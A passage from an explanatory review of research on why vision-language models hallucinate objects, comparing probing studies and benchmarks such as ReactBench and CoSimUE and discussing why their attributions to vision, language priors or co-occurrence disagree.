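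These results are consistent with the language model being at fault. Fu and colleagues also report that fine-tuning the language model made the models less biased toward particular answer options and improved their attention to the image. But matching points is very different from describing a room, and the tests did not measure whether the models invented objects.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) includes a test closer to object hallucination. The researchers trained probes at three stages to recognize objects in photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard labeled collection, and compared them with the models' written answers:

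| Model | Encoder output | After the connecting network | Language model's response vectors | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 57.6 | 38.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 70.0 |

In both models, almost all the information reached the language model. BLIP-2 then lost much of it, while InstructBLIP kept it nearly to the end but did not always express it in its answer. Some of the gap between what InstructBLIP kept and what it wrote may come from the scoring, since a probe always chooses one of the test's labels and a written answer may use a different word. When the researchers degraded the photographs, InstructBLIP's encoder score fell by 2.7 points but the score for its written answers fell by only 0.5, so image quality was not what limited those answers.

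The cause of failure also depended on the skill. *Response Wide Shut?* attributes poor counting mainly to the language model, but reports that the encoders captured little about how things were arranged, which hurt the models' answers about spatial relations.

### Where does the information go missing?

*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) used probes to look for the point where four models stop using visual information when they judge the slant of a textured surface. The models had different types of encoder, but every encoder captured the slant, and the problem arose where the image information met the language model.

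*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) followed the image tokens further and found that information about object outlines became clearer over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers, then dropped steeply. This differs somewhat from Fu and colleagues' finding that visual information stays available throughout, but the two studies tested different tasks. The final layers may discard outlines because they are used to choose the next word.

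The language model may also be worse at using visual details that have no name. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models matched things they could name much better than things they couldn't, although probes found enough information to match both kinds. Teaching the models made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap, which suggests that models often compare labels instead of shapes. But models trained directly on the matching task did even better, so they can learn to use visual details without names.

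*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that models had located the evidence in an image but had not made full use of it. Its method, which requires no training, uses attention in the deeper layers to find the part of the image that contains the evidence, then masks the image to highlight that part. This raised accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

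EAZY did nearly the opposite and improved captions by removing the regions that received the most attention. The two results are compatible because attention shows which region the model is using, not whether the model has interpreted it correctly. Highlighting a microwave would help the model answer a question about the microwave, but it might also make the model more likely to mistake it for a television.

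### When a probe gives the wrong impression

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but a probe can fail even when the information is there. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 14 encoders, including those in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The researchers retrained each probe 1,000 times with the answers shuffled to see what it could score by chance. A real score counted as better than chance only if it beat 95% of the shuffled ones.

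Even so, they warn that a score near the shuffled level does not mean the encoder missed the information. Their main probes used the average of an image's vectors. If only one of 576 vectors shows that a cup has a handle, that vector contributes just 1/576 of the average, so a probe may miss the handle. A language model receives the vectors separately and could still find it.

A language model can also make up for a weak encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked some of the attention that lets image patches exchange information inside CLIP. In three LVLMs, the language model could largely compensate by combining the information itself. A poor result from the encoder alone can therefore understate what the full model can do.

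### Testing several causes on the same models

Two studies from May 2026 compared several causes with a single set of models. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, wrote about 50,000 questions on 4,678 images, divided into four tasks, each meant to reveal a different cause:

- Co-occurrence: an object has been edited out of a familiar combination, such as the wheels under a skateboard.
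- Language priors: a familiar thing has an unusual attribute, such as a squirrel with spiky quills.
- Comparison between images: the model has to find a small change between two versions of a picture.
- Fine perception: the model has to count many similar objects.

These are the shares of correct answers for four of the models when they answered directly:

| Model | Missing object | Unusual attribute | Change between images | Counting |
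|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 29.3% | 35.4% | 27.3% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.6% | 53.4% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 64.5% | 55.4% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.0% | 56.3% | 79.9% | 69.3% |

Qwen3.5 was about 53 points better than the old LLaVA model at finding changes, but only 19 points better at noticing missing objects. It also did worse than the two older Qwen models at noticing missing objects. Zhou and colleagues conclude that vision has improved faster than resistance to co-occurrence and language priors. However, the scores for different tasks aren't directly comparable because the difficulty depends on the questions, as counting 18 cranes is harder than counting three.

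Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct's accuracy on unusual attributes by 8.0 points but lowered it by 10.0 on changes between images and by 8.6 on counting. This would make sense if reasoning can help a model correct a wrong expectation but can't supply a visual detail it has missed.

Zhou and colleagues then had a language model classify the errors from the written reasoning. In the task with unusual attributes, 49.8% of the errors came from stating the usual fact without properly checking the image. Another 33.3% came from finding the object but giving it its usual attribute. The model noticed the unusual attribute and then explained it away in only 13.2%. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of the information in a model, though, so models may ignore what they have seen in more than 13.2% of the errors. A probe might have found the unusual attribute, such as the squirrel's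 quills, in many of the other cases.

One result fits the language-prior explanation poorly. Some questions stated the usual fact, for example that squirrels normally have soft, gray fur, before asking what the image showed. Zhou and colleagues expected this to cause more errors, but models answered 78.1% of these questions correctly, compared with 67.7% of the questions asked directly. Stating the usual fact may have hinted that something in the picture was unusual.

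He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, compared the parts of a model instead. Their benchmark, CoSimUE, pairs COCO images with edited versions, so that the same question has opposite answers for the two. Some edits added objects that often accompany what is already there. Others were small random changes intended to test confusion between similar things. A model gets credit for a pair only if both answers are right:

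| What changed | Models compared | Co-occurrence pairs | Similarity pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger language model | LLaVA-1.6, 7 to 13 billion parameters | 61.0% → 62.4% | 71.8% → 71.8% |
| Higher-resolution encoder | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.7% → 34.9% | 44.6% → 47.7% |
| Full training instead of small additions (LoRA) | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.2% → 28.9% | 34.2% → 35.6% |
| Higher resolution and better instruction data | LLaVA-1.5-7B to LLaVA-1.6-7B | 34.9% → 61.0% | 47.7% → 71.8% |

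He and colleagues conclude that better language models mainly reduce co-occurrence errors, better encoders mainly reduce confusion between similar things, and improving vision and training together helps most. The evidence linking each component to one type of error is weak. The published percentages imply 174 similarity pairs, so the three-percentage-point gain from higher resolution amounts to about five pairs.

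The large improvement in the last row is more convincing, but LLaVA-1.6 has both higher resolution and new data. He and colleagues did not test the higher resolution without the new data, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. They also tested a third type of hallucination, in which a model confidently answers a question that can't be answered from the image, such as who owns a car. GPT-5 scored 38.6 out of 100 for expressing uncertainty, while the much older LLaVA-1.6-13B scored 60.0, so a stronger model is not always more cautious.

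### Why the published shares disagree

These studies used different models and tasks, which alone would produce different results. Che and colleagues studied captions from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, while Fu and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about points and depth. The studies' definitions of a cause differ even more. EAZY would count the invented baseball glove as visual bias because the glove depends on the ball in the image. ReactBench would probably call it a co-occurrence error. If a probe could tell from the encoder's output that there was no glove, *Hidden in plain sight* would attribute the error to the language model's failure to use that information.

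*Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, 2025) describes another definition, used by the benchmark HallusionBench. The benchmark attributes an error to language if a model answers correctly about an original image and gives the same answer after an edit has made it wrong. For example, GPT-4V recognized a famous optical illusion and did not change its answer when one of the lines was made longer. But a model would also repeat its answer if its encoder had missed the change. HallusionBench can therefore count a failure of vision as one of language, while EAZY can do the reverse.

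Even with agreed definitions, the shares need not add up to 100%, because one error can have two necessary causes. In the earlier example of a dining table, skewed training data and unclear visual evidence together put the odds at 2 to 1 in favor of a chair that was not there. Clearer evidence would prevent the error. Balanced training data would also prevent it, because the odds would start at 1 to 1 and the same unclear evidence would lower them to 1 to 2. Researchers who improved only the encoder would therefore attribute the whole error to vision, while researchers who balanced only the data would attribute all of it to co-occurrence.
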